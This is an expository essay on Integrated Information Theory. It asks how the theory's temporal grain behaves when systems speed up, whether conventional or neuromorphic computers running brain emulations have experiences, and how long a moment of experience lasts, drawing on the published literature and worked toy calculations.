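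The single unit that keeps its state with a probability of 0.99 at each micro update can serve as a numerical example. Its rate of change is increased while the micro update stays the same. For each speed, the table gives the τ with the highest φ_s under the revised measure, and the older φ_s for comparison.

| Speed | Probability of the same state after one update | Best τ, revised φ_s | Revised φ_s | Older φ_s (best τ is always 1) |
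|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.990 | 35 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| 10 times faster | 0.909 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 100 times faster | 0.566 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.500 | none | about 0 | about 0 |

These figures are derived from the published formulas. They do not account for the test that a macro unit's constituents must pass, which might rule out some values of τ.

Under the revised measure, a tenfold speed-up shrinks τ by a factor of nearly nine and hardly changes φ_s, almost as the idealised result predicts. At a hundred times the original speed, the unit loses most of its φ_s because it changes too much within a single micro update. Under the older measure, the best grain is one micro update at every speed, so the grain doesn't get shorter in seconds, and φ_s falls as soon as the unit speeds up. For this unit, the idealised result is a good approximation only under the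 revised measure, and only while the process remains slow compared with the micro update. Nobody can run the same check on a brain and its emulation, because it would require the tables for both.

### Systems with memory

Everything so far assumes that φ_s has a value. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argued that Φ, which the 2014 version of the theory used to find the grain, has no well-defined value for most physical systems. One objection was that the theory needed a measure of distance between states but gave no principled way to choose one. The current φ_s formula uses no such distance. Their other two objections, about memory and continuous states, also apply to the current version, and Barrett and colleagues repeated them in 2026.

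A system has memory, in this sense, if its next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one. Barrett and Mediano's example is a random walk, a number that goes up or down by one at each step with equal probability. A unit X is on whenever the number is above some threshold. If X is on now, what is the probability that it will still be on after the next step?

The probability that X stays on depends on how far the number is above the threshold. If X has only just switched on, the number is exactly one step above, and X has an even chance of switching off again. If X has been on for a long time, the number is probably far above the threshold and X will almost certainly stay on. X's being on now doesn't determine the probability, so the theorist has no single value to put in the table. Averaging over all the numbers above the threshold doesn't work either, because there are infinitely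 many and they cannot all be equally likely.

Barrett and Mediano add that memory at just one grain leaves Φ undefined, because the theorist has to compare all grains to find the highest value. They cite evidence of memory in brains at levels ranging from electrical recordings at the scalp to currents through single ion channels.

One possible repair is to treat all past histories as equally likely, work out the probability of the next state given the history, and lengthen the history until that probability settles. For some systems, including the random walk, it never settles. Such systems are called non-ergodic.

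Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, replace the table with trajectories, the whole course of a system's states over time. To find the effect of one part of a system on another, they set the first part to its present state, average over all possible states of everything else, and follow what happens to the second part. They argue that this works with or without memory, because physicists define a system's state so that the laws of nature determine its trajectory.

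Barrett and colleagues think this doesn't solve the problem. At some point the theorist has to work out how one part will evolve without knowing another part's present state, and so has to assign probabilities to that part's possible states. But if the system has memory, those probabilities aren't enough, because the first part's future also depends on what the other part did earlier. This objection seems right for any description that leaves out something relevant, as X leaves out the position of the random walk. Kleiner and Tull's premise holds for a complete description of a physical system, but the search for the right grain includes many incomplete descriptions.

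The 2026 procedure provides a better answer, although Marshall and colleagues do not present it as a reply to this objection. They derive the macro table from a complete micro table without memory, and they give equal weight to every history that matches a macro state. A macro unit therefore gets definite probabilities even if it would seem to an observer to have memory.

This kind of weighting gives X a definite probability of staying on in a random walk with only eight positions, four on each side of the threshold. X can switch off only from the position just above the threshold, and then only half the time, so the probability is 1 − (1/4 × 1/2), or 0.875. With a thousand positions on each side, it is 0.9995. Because the probability depends on the number of positions, it is not defined for an unlimited walk.

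Memory at coarse grains is therefore not a serious problem for the current theory if nature has a finest level with finitely many states and no memory. The evidence from scalp recordings and ion channels doesn't show that nature lacks such a level, since both are far coarser than the finest level of a brain. But this answer depends heavily on a finest level that nobody has described.

### Continuous states and continuous time

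Current physics gives little support to the idea of such a level. Barrett and colleagues point out that the most successful fundamental theories, including general relativity, electromagnetism and the standard model of particle physics, describe continuous fields changing in continuous time. Space and time might be discrete at extremely small scales, but Barrett and colleagues note that IIT's proponents don't base their discrete units on that possibility.

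Continuous states are a problem because the formulas give every possible state equal weight. The voltage across a neuron's membrane, for example, has no precise upper or lower limit, so the theorist can't spread probability evenly over all its possible values. Kleiner and Tull reply that the problem is less common than it looks, because an even spread exists whenever the values have firm limits. Where they don't, Kleiner and Tull average over a "sufficiently large" region around the present state. That makes the average finite, but the theorist has to choose the region, and the random walk shows that this choice can affect the result.

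The theorist could instead divide the continuous values into a finite number of states. Barrett and Mediano object that this would require a proof that Φ has an upper limit as the division gets finer. Marshall and colleagues have since allowed each unit only two states, which removes one way Φ could grow without limit.

The number of units can still grow. According to the 2022 theorem, the highest possible φ_s across a division is the number of connections it cuts. A one-way cut between two halves of a ten-unit system severs 25 connections, and in a thousand-unit system it severs 250,000. Each finite system has an upper limit, but if matter can be divided into ever more units, the theorem sets no single limit across all descriptions of that matter. There might then be no description with the highest φ_s. Under Kleiner and Tull's convention, a search without a maximum returns the empty system,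 which would mean that nothing there is conscious.

Continuous time raises a similar question about the step, because a transition table covers one step and continuous time has no next step. Kleiner and Tull mention that a theorist could instead use the rate at which probabilities are changing at the present instant, the probabilities after some fixed interval, or the limiting probabilities in the distant future and past. They prefer the last option, where those limits exist.

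They do not discuss speed, but whether speed matters depends on the choice. For example, a unit's state might gradually become independent of its starting state, so that the probability of finding it in the same state after a time *t* is ½(1 + e^(−*t*/*T*)), with a *T* of 100 milliseconds. Running the unit 1,000 times faster reduces *T* to 0.1 milliseconds. The results below follow from that formula.

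| What the theorist uses | Original | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rate of change of the probability | −5 per second | −5,000 per second |
| Probability after a fixed 100 milliseconds | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Probability in the distant future | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A definition based on rates of change gives the faster unit a thousand times the value, and a theory built on it would have seconds in its basic formula. If the definition uses a fixed interval of 100 milliseconds, the faster unit's present state has no effect on its state at the end of the interval. If the definition uses the distant future instead, speed makes no difference, but only because both units end up at 0.50 whatever state they start in. Any system whose starting state eventually stops affecting it would have no integrated information on that definition. Kleiner and Tull say they don't find their definitions satisfying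 as a general version of IIT. They offer them to show that the theory's core structure doesn't depend on discrete time.

IIT's rule is to try every step length and keep the one that gives the highest φ_s. Suppose the theorist applies this rule to the same forgetful unit, with no minimum step length. Under the older definition of φ_s, a shorter step always gives a higher value, because the unit is less likely to have changed. φ_s approaches 1 as the step approaches zero, so no step length is the best. Under the revised definition, a very short step gives a low φ_s because the outcome is almost certain. φ_s is highest, at about 0.43, when the step is 0.717 × *T*, which is about 72 milliseconds for the original unit and 72 microseconds for the fast one.

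For this unit, the revised measure has a maximum even in continuous time, and the grain at which it occurs shrinks in exact proportion to the speed-up. IIT's proponents revised the measure for other reasons, and one unit proves little about brains. But if the revised measure is the right one, this example suggests that the idealised scaling result doesn't depend on time having a smallest step.

IIT's proponents have a more radical response to objections from physics. They deny that space and time are fundamental. Marshall and colleagues avoid speaking of grouping units "over space" or "over time", and write that the framework "does not require spacetime to be fundamental". On their view, the transition table is the universe itself, not a description of a physical universe made of something else, and it needs no mass or charge underneath it. Fallon and Blackmon (2021), in *IIT’s Scientific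 Counter-Revolution*, argue that such claims about physical reality are essential to the theory and that its readers have paid them too little attention.

If the table is the universe, then a universe whose updates all took half as long would have the same table and so be the same universe. One system can be faster than another only by doing more of its own processing in the same number of shared micro updates. This fits well with the absence of seconds from the formulas, but it is less convincing as a reply to Barrett and colleagues. Saying that spacetime isn't fundamental doesn't supply a table, and someone would still have to show that a network of on/off units can reproduce the observations that physicists describe with continuous fields.

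Barrett and colleagues suggest changing the theory so that everything is calculated from the present configuration of the electromagnetic field, with no reference to past or future states. Such a theory would have no update grain, so it would need another way to divide a second of experience into moments, if it divided it at all. Speed might still matter, because moving the same electric charge in a thousandth of the time takes a thousand times the current, and a stronger current produces a stronger magnetic field. A fast brain and a slow one might therefore never have the same field configuration.

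Barrett and Mediano also mention a way to keep discrete grains, using Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how quickly a system produces new information. For ergodic systems, it is well defined as an upper limit over all grains. Unlike φ_s and Φ, it is a rate, so running a system *k* times faster multiplies its entropy per second by *k*. A version of IIT built on it could therefore give a faster mind a higher value at every moment, even if nothing else changed.

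## What is the grain of a computer, and does its clock speed matter?

The speed-scaling result holds for two systems that share a transition probability matrix. A brain and a computer that emulates it don't share one, even if the program reproduces every nerve impulse correctly, because the computer's matrix describes its physical parts, not the neurons in the program. Under IIT, whether a fast emulation is a fast mind therefore depends on how the machine is built, and the theory's proponents think an emulation on an ordinary computer is not a mind.

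### Why the hardware counts and the program does not

Under IIT, only what one can manipulate and observe counts as physical. An engineer can change the voltage of a simulated neuron only by changing the contents of some memory cells, and what happens next depends on how those cells are connected to the rest of the chip. On this view, the simulated neuron is a description of the cells and has no effects of its own.

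Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, compare an emulated brain to a computer simulation of a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. But the computer is as real as a brain, so we can still ask whether it is conscious. Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny complexes, because each part of a digital circuit exchanges signals with only a few others.

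The star analogy illustrates their view but doesn't establish it. The dispute is about whether consciousness is like gravity, which a simulated star lacks, or like addition, which a simulated calculator does perform. IIT's proponents think it is like gravity because they identify experience with a structure of causes and effects, which a machine may lack even if it behaves perfectly. Albantakis and colleagues make the same point without a simulation. A feed-forward network, in which signals never return to where they came from, always has a φ_s of zero. Yet for any network with feedback, it is possible to build a feed-forward one with the same input-output behaviour.

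### A computer with 117 units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, which they revised in March 2025, analysed a computer small enough for the calculations. It simulates a system of four on/off units called P, Q, R and S. The computer itself has 117 units and resembles a conventional machine with a stored program. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, explain how it works:

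1. Four data units, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation.
2. Program and instruction registers hold the transition table of the four-unit system.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, combines the current state with the table to produce the next state.
4. Buffer units hold the next state until the clock allows the data units to take it over.

The computer takes eight hardware updates to simulate one step of the original system, and its data units don't change while it computes the next state. Reading those units once every eight updates gives the same sequence of states as the original system, for as long as both run.

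| | Simulated system | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φ_s of the whole | above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | 1, containing all four units | 24 small ones |
| Φ | high for a system of its size | at most 6 in each complex |

The clock offers a simple explanation of why the computer's φ_s is zero, although this explanation is derived from the definitions. A conventional clock ticks no matter what the registers contain. If nothing else in the machine affects the clock, cutting the connections to it from the rest of the machine changes nothing, and a system that can be divided without changing anything has a φ_s of zero. The clock can still be a complex by itself. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) lists the clock and the memory registers among the parts of the computer that have some φ_s.

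Findlay and colleagues then had the computer simulate a different system. Marshall and colleagues describe one such system, made of four units that follow Rule 110, under which each unit's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Its cause-effect structure is very different from that of P, Q, R and S. The computer simulated the new system just as faithfully, but the computer's own cause-effect structures stayed simple and much the same. What its 24 complexes experience, if anything, therefore has little to do with the program.

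Marshall and colleagues report that the computer fails to reproduce the simulated system's structure even at coarser grains. Since a simulated step takes eight updates, each data unit, together with some of the circuitry that determines its next state, might form a macro unit with a τ of eight. But the units that IIT permits do not correspond to the units of the simulation, and too many signals pass through the same bottlenecks.

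Under the rules in *Intrinsic units*, a micro unit can belong to, or relay signals for, only one macro unit. This is why a bottleneck is so damaging. P′ can affect Q′, and R′ can affect S′, only through the multiplexer. If the theorist assigns the shared parts of the multiplexer to P′, the other three data units lose their routes of influence.

There are too many coarse descriptions of the computer to check them all. By the formula for counting mappings, even ten units have 2^(2^80) − 2 possible mappings over eight updates, a number with roughly 4 × 10²³ digits. The negative result at coarse grains therefore rests on an argument about the architecture, and that argument depends on the rules that prohibit macro units from sharing parts. Marshall and colleagues use the same argument to extend the result to much larger computers, which would have the same kind of bottlenecks.

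If they are right, the emulation from the opening example would feel no pain on such a computer at any speed, so slowing it down would not spare it any. A more efficient program would not change this. If it needed four updates per simulated step instead of eight, the simulation would run twice as fast, but the rest of the machine would still not affect the clock, and the whole would still have a φ_s of zero.

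Under the revised φ_s, however, the four-unit system would score zero at the finest grain, just like the computer, because both systems are perfectly predictable. Restoring the contrast would require repeating the study with noisy units. Marshall and colleagues plan to add controlled randomness to both the simulated system and the simulator in their next studies.

### What a faster clock changes

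The small computer's clock is one of its parts. The model's smallest step is one update of the units, and several updates happen between clock ticks. Real chips have the same distinction between updates and ticks. Nobody has calculated φ_s for a real chip, so the derivation below is for a simplified one.

A clocked chip has registers, which store bits, and logic gates, which compute new bits from the stored ones. At each tick, the registers store the gates' latest outputs. The gates then take a moment to settle on new outputs, after which nothing changes until the next tick. *Intermediate States* (2019), a blog post about computer hardware, describes the unsettled values as noise that a working computer has to ignore. Engineers can ignore them by waiting for the gates to settle, but a theorist searching for the grain has to include them, because they are also states of the chip.

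Raising the clock speed shortens the wait, while the gates settle no faster than before. Suppose they need 0.4 nanoseconds:

| Clock speed | Length of a cycle | Settling | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigahertz | 1 nanosecond | 0.4 nanoseconds | 0.6 nanoseconds |
| 2 gigahertz | 0.5 nanoseconds | 0.4 nanoseconds | 0.1 nanoseconds |
| 2.5 gigahertz | 0.4 nanoseconds | 0.4 nanoseconds | none |

Above 2.5 gigahertz, the registers would take in values before the gates had finished computing them, so a faster clock would require faster gates. A higher clock speed is therefore not the uniform speed-up that leaves φ_s and Φ unchanged.

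Between ticks, a register depends mainly on itself. According to *Synchronizing Rhythms of Logic* (2024), memory often consists of flip-flops made of cross-connected NAND gates. A NAND gate is off only when both of its inputs are on. While a simple two-gate flip-flop holds its bit, each gate inverts the other, so one stays on and the other stays off. This pair has the same φ_s as the copying pair, in which each unit copies the other instead of inverting it. A register can therefore be a small complex. The surrounding gates can't join it during the hold, because they read the register but can't affect it until the next tick.

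Two registers, A and B, that copy each other at every tick show how the clock affects a larger system. Suppose a cycle lasts 100 micro updates, each register is a single unit, and the clock is background. During most updates each register keeps its own value, so cutting the connections between them makes no difference and the pair has a φ_s of zero. The update that contains the tick doesn't change this, because a positive φ_s requires the registers to affect each other both in the update just before the present state and in the one just after it, and the ticks are 100 updates apart.

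Registers can influence each other at a longer grain if the step is long enough to reach back to the last tick and forward to the next one. Halfway between two ticks, the step must last just over half a cycle, or 51 updates. Right after a tick, it must last a full cycle. The clock therefore sets a minimum grain for any complex whose registers influence each other only at ticks. At one gigahertz, this minimum varies between about half a nanosecond and one nanosecond, and doubling the clock speed halves it.

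Whether the pair is a complex depends on which version of φ_s is right. Under the older version, a single register that keeps its bit without error has a φ_s of 1 over one update. Over a cycle, the pair has a φ_s of 0.69 if each copy succeeds nine times in ten, and 1 if every copy succeeds, so its φ_s can equal a single register's but never exceed it. If copying a bit is even slightly less reliable than holding it, the registers remain separate complexes. Their grain is then a single update, and the clock speed has no effect on it.

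The revised φ_s reverses this result. A register that almost never loses its bit now has a φ_s close to zero. The pair has about 0.30 over a cycle if each copy succeeds nine times in ten. For most of the cycle, the pair is then the complex, and its grain shrinks as the clock speeds up. (The registers still have to lose a bit occasionally. If they never did, their φ_s would be exactly zero and they couldn't serve as constituents of a macro unit.)

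Tononi and Koch expected a computer's small complexes to exist "at the very fast temporal scale of the computer clock". In this example, they do under the revised measure, but under the older one they are much faster than the clock. Real chips are far more reliable than a register that miscopies one bit in ten. Under the revised measure, the pair's φ_s on a real chip would also be close to zero, and its exact value would depend on the rates of very rare errors.

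A richly interconnected set of registers might have more φ_s than any of its members even under the older measure, but the bottlenecks in a conventional computer make this less likely. On either measure, a faster clock can at most speed up complexes of a bit or two. It doesn't give the emulated brain a faster mind, because according to IIT the emulated brain has no mind.

### Chips with the physical structure of a neural network

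Marshall and colleagues restrict their negative conclusion to conventional architectures and leave the question open for neuromorphic computers, in which many small circuits act as neurons, working in parallel and signalling each other when they fire. A conventional computer might use the same few circuits to update a million simulated neurons in turn, whereas a fully neuromorphic one would have a separate circuit for each neuron and a physical connection for each synapse.

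IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a human being if it met all of the theory's requirements and had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, attributes to Tononi and Koch the view that a neuromorphic device with the brain's connectivity and dynamics would be conscious, but an emulation on a conventional computer would not.

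Some neuromorphic chips are also fast. BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, has analogue circuits in which the voltage on a capacitor follows the same kind of equation as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, but changes much faster. The second-generation chip, BrainScaleS-2, runs nominally about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, so a change that takes 10 milliseconds in a neuron takes about 10 microseconds on the chip. No clock sets the pace of these circuits, so speeding them up shortens the process itself, whereas a faster clock on a conventional chip only removes idle time.

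The speed-scaling result could apply to this kind of hardware. If a network on the chip had the same macro table as a network of living neurons, and the same description had the highest φ_s in both, the chip's grain would be about a thousandth as long. The chip's complex would then be a fast mind in the sense the opening example requires, though a very small one.

That condition is hard to meet, because signal delays would have to shrink by the same factor as everything else. The connections would also have to match, and BrainScaleS sends signals between its neurons through shared digital circuits, which might create a bottleneck of the kind that breaks up a conventional computer. The nominal speed-up describes the neuron circuits and doesn't establish that the whole chip has the causal structure of a brain running 1,000 times faster.

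Marshall and colleagues propose to program a model of a neuromorphic computer to simulate a small system, and then compare the cause-effect structures of the two. They name BrainScaleS as a possible platform. They can derive the machine's transition table from its design, which is impossible with a brain. But φ_s is harder to calculate for a neuromorphic machine, because it lacks the bottlenecks that lower a conventional computer's φ_s and provide shortcuts in the calculation. They therefore plan to examine only the most promising states and divisions, and to estimate the resulting error on networks small enough for an exact calculation.

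They allow for several outcomes. The machine might have hardly any integrated structure, a rich structure that matches that of the simulated system, or a rich structure unrelated to the simulation. In the last case, IIT would imply that the machine is conscious but that its experience isn't the one the program represents. A machine simulating a brain in pain might then feel something else, and the speed of the simulation would be a poor guide to the length of the machine's own moments.

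### Could the grain of the program count instead?

Functionalists hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs it. On this view, a faithful brain emulation is conscious on an ordinary computer, and speeding up the program speeds up the mind. Whether speed matters for welfare when two minds perform equal computations is then an ethical question.

An old objection to functionalism also concerns the choice of description. An observer who labels the successive states of a rock cleverly enough can match them to the steps of almost any computation. If such a match were enough for consciousness, the rock would be conscious, and how many experiences it had per second would depend on the observer's labels.

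Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, respond by requiring that the states of the computation be real distinctions in the machine. If an engineer changes one of these states, the machine must then behave as the computation specifies for that change. The rock fails this test because heating or chipping it will not produce the results that the labels imply.

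Their toy example has two on/off variables, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* turns on if exactly one of *u* and the old value of *x* is on. A machine with one register for *x* and one for *y* passes the test, because an engineer can hold *y* at a fixed value by clamping its register. A feed-forward circuit with separate parts for every step can produce the same outputs, but it fails because no single part is *y* from one step to the next. Kanai and Ma therefore agree with IIT's proponents that identical behaviour is not enough.

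Kanai and Ma don't claim that present computers are conscious, and they say that a stored-program computer may or may not meet their requirement. Under their definitions, the 117-unit computer would probably count as realising the four-unit system. P′, Q′, R′ and S′ persist from one step to the next, and changing P′ at the right point in the cycle alters the rest of the simulation as changing P would alter the original. Kanai and Ma also require that the current state of the chosen variables, together with the input and any intervention, determine their next state. The four data units meet this condition when read once every eight hardware updates, but not when read at every update, because whether they change then depends on the clock. The computer would therefore qualify at the grain of the simulation, where IIT's proponents find no matching complex.

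Kanai and Ma trace the disagreement to the choice of grain. They object, among other things, that IIT's analysis of computers takes the hardware elements as its units, which they regard as a choice made from outside the system. This objection is only partly fair to the current theory. The search in *Intrinsic units* does not require a complex to consist of transistors or logic gates, but it does exclude the kind of unit that Kanai and Ma have in mind, such as a weighted mixture of many hardware variables. Two such mixtures can draw on the same variables, whereas two macro units cannot share a constituent. The ban on sharing also prevents the multiplexer from serving all four data units. If IIT's proponents relaxed it, they might have to reconsider their verdict on the computer, but they would also need another way to avoid counting the same causal power twice.

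The other disagreement is about exclusion. Kanai and Ma do not assume that only one grain of a system can be conscious. A simulation might then support experience at its own coarse grain even if the hardware supports a different experience at a finer one. They conclude that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on exclusion, but they don't argue that exclusion is false. Their view avoids IIT's conclusion but does not replace its method for finding the grain, because they offer no finished rule for deciding which of a system's many grains matter for consciousness.

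Kanai and Ma's formal definitions match the states and transitions of two systems step by step, in discrete time, without requiring that a step last equally long in both. An emulation could therefore realise the same organisation as a brain while running 1,000 times faster. But if the timing is itself part of what makes the brain conscious, they would require the simulation to reproduce it, and a version that ran too fast might fail.

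Without exclusion, it is also harder to say how much experience a machine has per second. A chip might have nanosecond-long experiences in its registers, and an emulation on that chip might have experiences a million times longer. Both would occur in the same hardware during the same second, with no single grain at which to count them.

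## How long is a moment of experience, and how many fit into a second?

IIT's proponents believe the brain has a single grain, but counting its experiences also requires knowing how long that grain lasts. Nobody can calculate φ_s for a brain, so the evidence has to come from experiments on perception. These experiments give durations from about a hundredth of a second to several seconds, partly because they measure different things.

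### What experiments on perception measure

*All in Good Time* (Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig, 2020) argues that people become conscious of what they see in discrete steps. Much of its evidence comes from experiments with lines on a screen. A vertical line appears in the centre, followed by pairs of lines further and further out on either side, so the observer sees two streams of lines spreading outwards. One of the lines is broken, with its lower half shifted slightly to the left or right. The observer sees the whole stream as shifted in that direction, although its other lines are straight. If a later line in the stream has the opposite shift, the two cancel out, and the observer can't report either shift separately.

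Shifts combine in this way over as much as 450 milliseconds, depending on the observer. But two shifts that are close together don't combine if one comes at the end of one window and the other at the start of the next. This is hard to explain if the brain blurs its input continuously, because any two nearby shifts should then combine.

These windows differ from the frames of a film. The first window starts when the lines appear, so the number of windows in a second may depend on how often something new comes into view. The observer also sees the lines move, so their experience includes an order of events within the window. The visual system combines features over 450 milliseconds, but φ_s need not be greatest at that step length.

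Other researchers have looked for a regular frame rate in the alpha rhythm, an electrical oscillation in the brain of about ten cycles per second. If each cycle is one frame of 100 milliseconds, two flashes 50 milliseconds apart have an even chance of landing in the same frame and looking like one. At 12.5 cycles per second, a frame lasts 80 milliseconds and the chance falls to three in eight. People with a faster alpha rhythm should therefore be better at telling two flashes from one. Samaha and Postle (2015) reported this correlation in *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*. But Buergers and Noppeney (2022), in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding within and across the senses*, tested twenty people over several days and found that alpha frequency made no difference.

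Even a solid correlation would not show that experience comes in frames, because any process of limited speed merges events that are close together in time. The needle of a slow voltmeter moves continuously, yet it shows two quick pulses as one. Proponents of frames therefore need evidence of boundaries between frames, such as Herzog and his co-authors claim to have found, and not just evidence that people can't tell close events apart. White (2018) also criticises the idea of frames in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*

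*Time consciousness* (2021) goes further and treats the short, discrete "functional moments" found in such experiments as unconscious. On this view, the brain combines them into longer, continuous moments that are conscious and last several seconds, so one second is only part of a moment of experience.

Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024), in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, distinguish the length of the felt present from the length of an instant. The felt present is the stretch of time that a person seems to take in at once. William James thought it could last as long as 12 seconds. Later estimates are shorter. One of about 3 seconds is based partly on how far apart identical sounds can be before people stop hearing a rhythm in them. Another, based on briefly flashed pictures, is 750 milliseconds, and some estimates are as low as 300 milliseconds. An instant is the shortest part of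 the present that a person can distinguish. Experimenters estimate its length indirectly, by finding how close together two stimuli must be to seem simultaneous or how fast a light must flicker to look steady. The results lie between 10 and 60 milliseconds.

| What the estimate describes | Length | Number that fit end to end in a second |
|---|---|---|
| Felt instant | 10–60 milliseconds | 17–100 |
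| One alpha cycle | about 100 milliseconds | 10 |
| Window in which line shifts combine | up to 450 milliseconds | 2 or more |
| Felt present | 300 milliseconds to 12 seconds | 3 or fewer |

IIT's proponents associate the grain with the felt instant. Marshall and colleagues suggest an update grain of around 30 milliseconds for the brain, assuming its units are minicolumns (small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex). Comolatti and colleagues also use 30 milliseconds but assume the units are single neurons. Nobody derived the figure from the causal properties of either kind of unit. It matches the perceptual thresholds, for which Marshall and colleagues cite White's article. White's doubts about frames don't undermine that use, since a threshold can be real even if experience doesn't come in frames.

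The match is not yet evidence for the theory, though. Comolatti and colleagues predict that felt instants should be about as long as the grain of the brain's units, which they expect to depend on how fast synapses and cells respond. To test the prediction, researchers would have to work out the grain from the physiology before looking at the perceptual data.

### Why a bird's faster vision doesn't reveal its grain

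Animals differ greatly in how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady to them. The threshold is about 60 hertz in humans and about 146 hertz in the pied flycatcher, a small songbird that catches insects in flight. One cycle of the light lasts about 17 milliseconds at the human threshold and about 7 at the bird's. This difference doesn't by itself show that the flycatcher has 2.4 times as many moments of experience per second, though some ethicists treat such thresholds as a clue to how much time an animal experiences.

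Under IIT, a higher flicker threshold doesn't imply more moments of experience per second. The threshold depends on every step between the light and the animal's response, and the slowest step limits it. If the light-sensitive cells in the eye respond slowly, they smooth out the flicker before it reaches the complex. Faster cells could then raise the threshold without changing the animal's grain. The threshold also rises in brighter light, and it seems implausible that brighter light alone gives an animal more moments per second.

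A high threshold also doesn't prove that the grain is short. A circuit outside the complex can detect rapid flicker and send on a slow signal that distinguishes a flickering light from a steady one. Human hearing works similarly. Comolatti and colleagues point out that some neurons in the brainstem detect differences of microseconds between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. People are not aware of these intervals, but may use them to hear where a sound comes from. If the finest interval a nervous system can detect were the length of a moment of experience, a person who could detect a difference of ten microseconds would have 100,000 moments per second.

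Flicker thresholds are therefore weak evidence about the grain in either direction. They are somewhat more useful for humans, because humans can also report how the light looks and because several kinds of human threshold fall in the same range.

### How a short state can feel like a long stretch of time

Someone listening to the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony hears three short notes and then a longer one. When the fourth note sounds, the first three are still part of the experience, as notes that have just gone by. Comolatti and colleagues propose that all four belong to a single experience, which depends on a single state of the brain. This would explain how people can hear a melody even if the brain's grain is 30 milliseconds.

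The model has seven on/off units in a row, numbered here from 1 at the older end to 7 at the newer end. Each unit has a strong connection to one neighbour, a weaker one to itself and a very weak one to its other neighbour. A second row, outside the complex, receives sounds at the newer end and passes them along one unit at a time. Each unit in the main row adopts the state of the unit beside it in the second row, so unit 7 reflects the latest sound, unit 6 the sound before it, and so on. If each step takes 30 milliseconds, the seven units together hold a trace of the last 210 milliseconds.

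Comolatti and colleagues look for the feeling of time in the row's cause-effect structure, because a trace alone is not enough. A row of lamps could hold the same pattern, and an observer who knew how the lamps worked could read off the order of the sounds, but the lamps would not experience that order. Because the connections between units are stronger in one direction, a group of neighbouring units has its cause nearer one end of the row and its effect nearer the other. For example, the group of units 3 to 6 has its cause in units 4 to 6 and its effect in units 3 to 5, so it points from the newer end to the older end.

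The groups are also related to one another:

- Units 2 to 6 contain two smaller groups, 3 to 6 at the newer end and 2 to 5 at the older end.
- Those two groups overlap in units 3 to 5, which are a group with a cause and an effect of their own.
- Joined together, they make up units 2 to 6 again, with nothing left over.

Comolatti and colleagues argue that felt time has the same pattern. The present contains shorter stretches, such as a note, a pause, or a note with the pause after it. They call these stretches "moments", though each is only part of a moment of experience. Each stretch seems to slip away towards the past. Longer stretches contain shorter ones, and neighbouring stretches overlap and together form a longer stretch without a gap. Of the 127 possible groups in the row, 79 have a cause and an effect that don't reduce to those of their parts, and nearly a third of those 79 are runs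 of neighbouring units. In a grid whose connections are equally strong in both directions, causes and effects coincide, and according to IIT this produces a feeling of space instead of time.

On this account, the felt length of the present depends on how many units the row has, not on how long the state lasts. With a grain of 30 milliseconds, a row would need 100 units to hold a present of 3 seconds and 400 to hold James's 12 seconds. The 210 milliseconds are only a convenient figure for a small model.

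On this account, a row that runs 1,000 times faster, with the same causal structure and in the same state, would therefore have the same felt present, though Comolatti and colleagues don't discuss such a case. Its seven units would hold a trace of only 0.21 milliseconds of clock time. A single cycle of the A above middle C lasts 2.3 milliseconds, about eleven times as long. Like the fast viewer of a film, the row would need faster input to go through the same states.

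Adding units has the opposite effect. If the slow row had fourteen units instead of seven, each experience would contain a present twice as long, but the grain could stay the same. The number of grains per second would then stay the same too, so a creature can have longer felt presents without having more of them per second.

Something similar may be true when time seems to slow down in an emergency. The model describes only the feeling that time passes, not how fast it seems to pass. But Comolatti and colleagues suggest that changes in connection strength could alter the flow, even if the units were no more active, and that this might explain the effects of strong emotion, meditation and some drugs.

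All this is still a conjecture about seven idealised units. The calculation assumes that the row belongs to a larger complex, and nobody knows where in the brain such rows are, although Comolatti and colleagues suggest the regions that process sound. They propose testing the idea by artificially activating units in a row. Activating units near the newer end should make a person hear something as happening now, while activating units near the older end should make it seem to have happened earlier. A positive result would show that position in the row matters for felt time, but other theories that use a delay line could predict the same result.

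### Does this explain why experience seems continuous?

This account addresses a problem that dates from an earlier version of the theory. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch suggested that if two successive experiences involve the same mechanisms, they should occupy separate windows of time, because otherwise the same causes would count twice. On this view, the stream of consciousness would be a series of snapshots that only seems continuous, although a snapshot could contain motion.

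Critics who start from the experience of time objected that this undermines IIT's central claim. If an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, each feature of the experience needs a counterpart in the structure. Experience seems continuous, but the structures come one after another with nothing to connect them. Calling the continuity an illusion doesn't help, because people experience the illusion too, so it also needs a counterpart.

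The critics gave the example of three beats separated by bursts of noise. The listener hears the beats as a rhythm, with the second beat following the first. If each sound had its own snapshot, the sequence would be beat, noise, beat, noise, beat, and nothing would link one beat directly to the next. Music can also have two rhythms at once, so a listener may follow changes on a short and a long timescale within the same present. They proposed that IIT's proponents add time to their list of properties that every experience has.

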